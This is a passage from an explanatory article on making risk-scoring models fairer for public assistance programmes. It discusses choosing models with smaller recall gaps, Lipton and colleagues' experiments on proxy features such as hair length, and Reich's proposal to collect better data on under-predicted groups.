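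The office would avoid that complaint if it gave the extra plans to the people with the next highest scores, whatever their ethnicity. It would reach more people in need, probably including more Hispanic people, but the recall ratio might barely change. In the earlier example with two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the ratio was still only 0.45 when recall in the better-served group reached 20%.

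### Choose a fairer model

An agency can train many models, measure each one's recall by group, and use the model with the smallest gap among those with acceptable precision. If race is not an input to the model, no one's score depends directly on their own race, and the agency can compare its choice to designing a fairer exam, which *Ricci* allows. But the agency has still used results by race to choose the model, so some legal risk remains. Rodolfa and colleagues object that this makes the same trade-off as separate cut-offs, only less openly, but courts may treat the two differently. The agency may also find that none of its models is fair, as happened in Johnson County.

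Some methods use the protected attribute during training to produce a model that does not need it afterwards. Lipton and colleagues show how this can go wrong by simulating an employer that had hired people purely on work experience, of which men had more. They trained a model to hire men and women at equal rates without using sex as an input, and it used hair length instead. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted long-haired men with less, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

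They found a milder version of this in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. To imitate past bias, they changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, then applied the same kind of training. Of the 43 applicants the model newly rejected, five were women whose other details looked more typical of men. The training could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs made the rates almost equal, and accuracy was less than one point lower than with the training method.

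These experiments concern selection rates, but a similar argument applies to recall. An agency that knows each person's group and ranks people correctly within it can match the recall of any equal-recall list, using no more places, by taking the highest scores in each group. It can use any places left over to raise recall in every group. A model without group membership as an input can at best match this. If its other inputs reveal the group almost perfectly, it can recreate separate cut-offs indirectly, which Lipton and colleagues think should be no less suspect in law than explicit ones.

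### Get better data on the people the model misses

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes improving the predictions for a group instead of lowering its cut-off. Reich calls this "affirmative information", in contrast to affirmative action. It addresses a problem that arises even when a model ignores group membership. If the data explain only part of the differences between people, scores get pulled towards the group's average:

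expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true value,

where γ is the share of the variation within the group that the data explain. Reich's example is a borrower's ability to repay, but the true value could equally be how much help someone needs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that the average is 40 in one group and 60 in the other, and that γ is 0.5 in both. A person whose true need is 80 can expect a score of 60 in the first group and 70 in the second. If better data raise γ to 0.75 in the first group, that person's expected score rises to 70 as well.

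When γ is equal in both groups, the resulting gap in recall is widest at a high cut-off, so the idea is especially relevant to a small programme. Reich finds that in selective lending better data can work like affirmative action, giving creditworthy people in the lower-scoring group a better chance of a loan, and can also raise the lender's return. In an assistive programme, the equivalent gain would be reaching more people in need with the same number of places.

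Collecting more data takes time, because staff may have to recover paper records, link files from other departments or interview people, and recall may still be unequal afterwards. If the Los Angeles office collected extra data only on Hispanic people, it would again be treating people differently by ethnicity. It could instead seek more data on everyone with little information on file, then measure recall by group to see whether the gap had narrowed.
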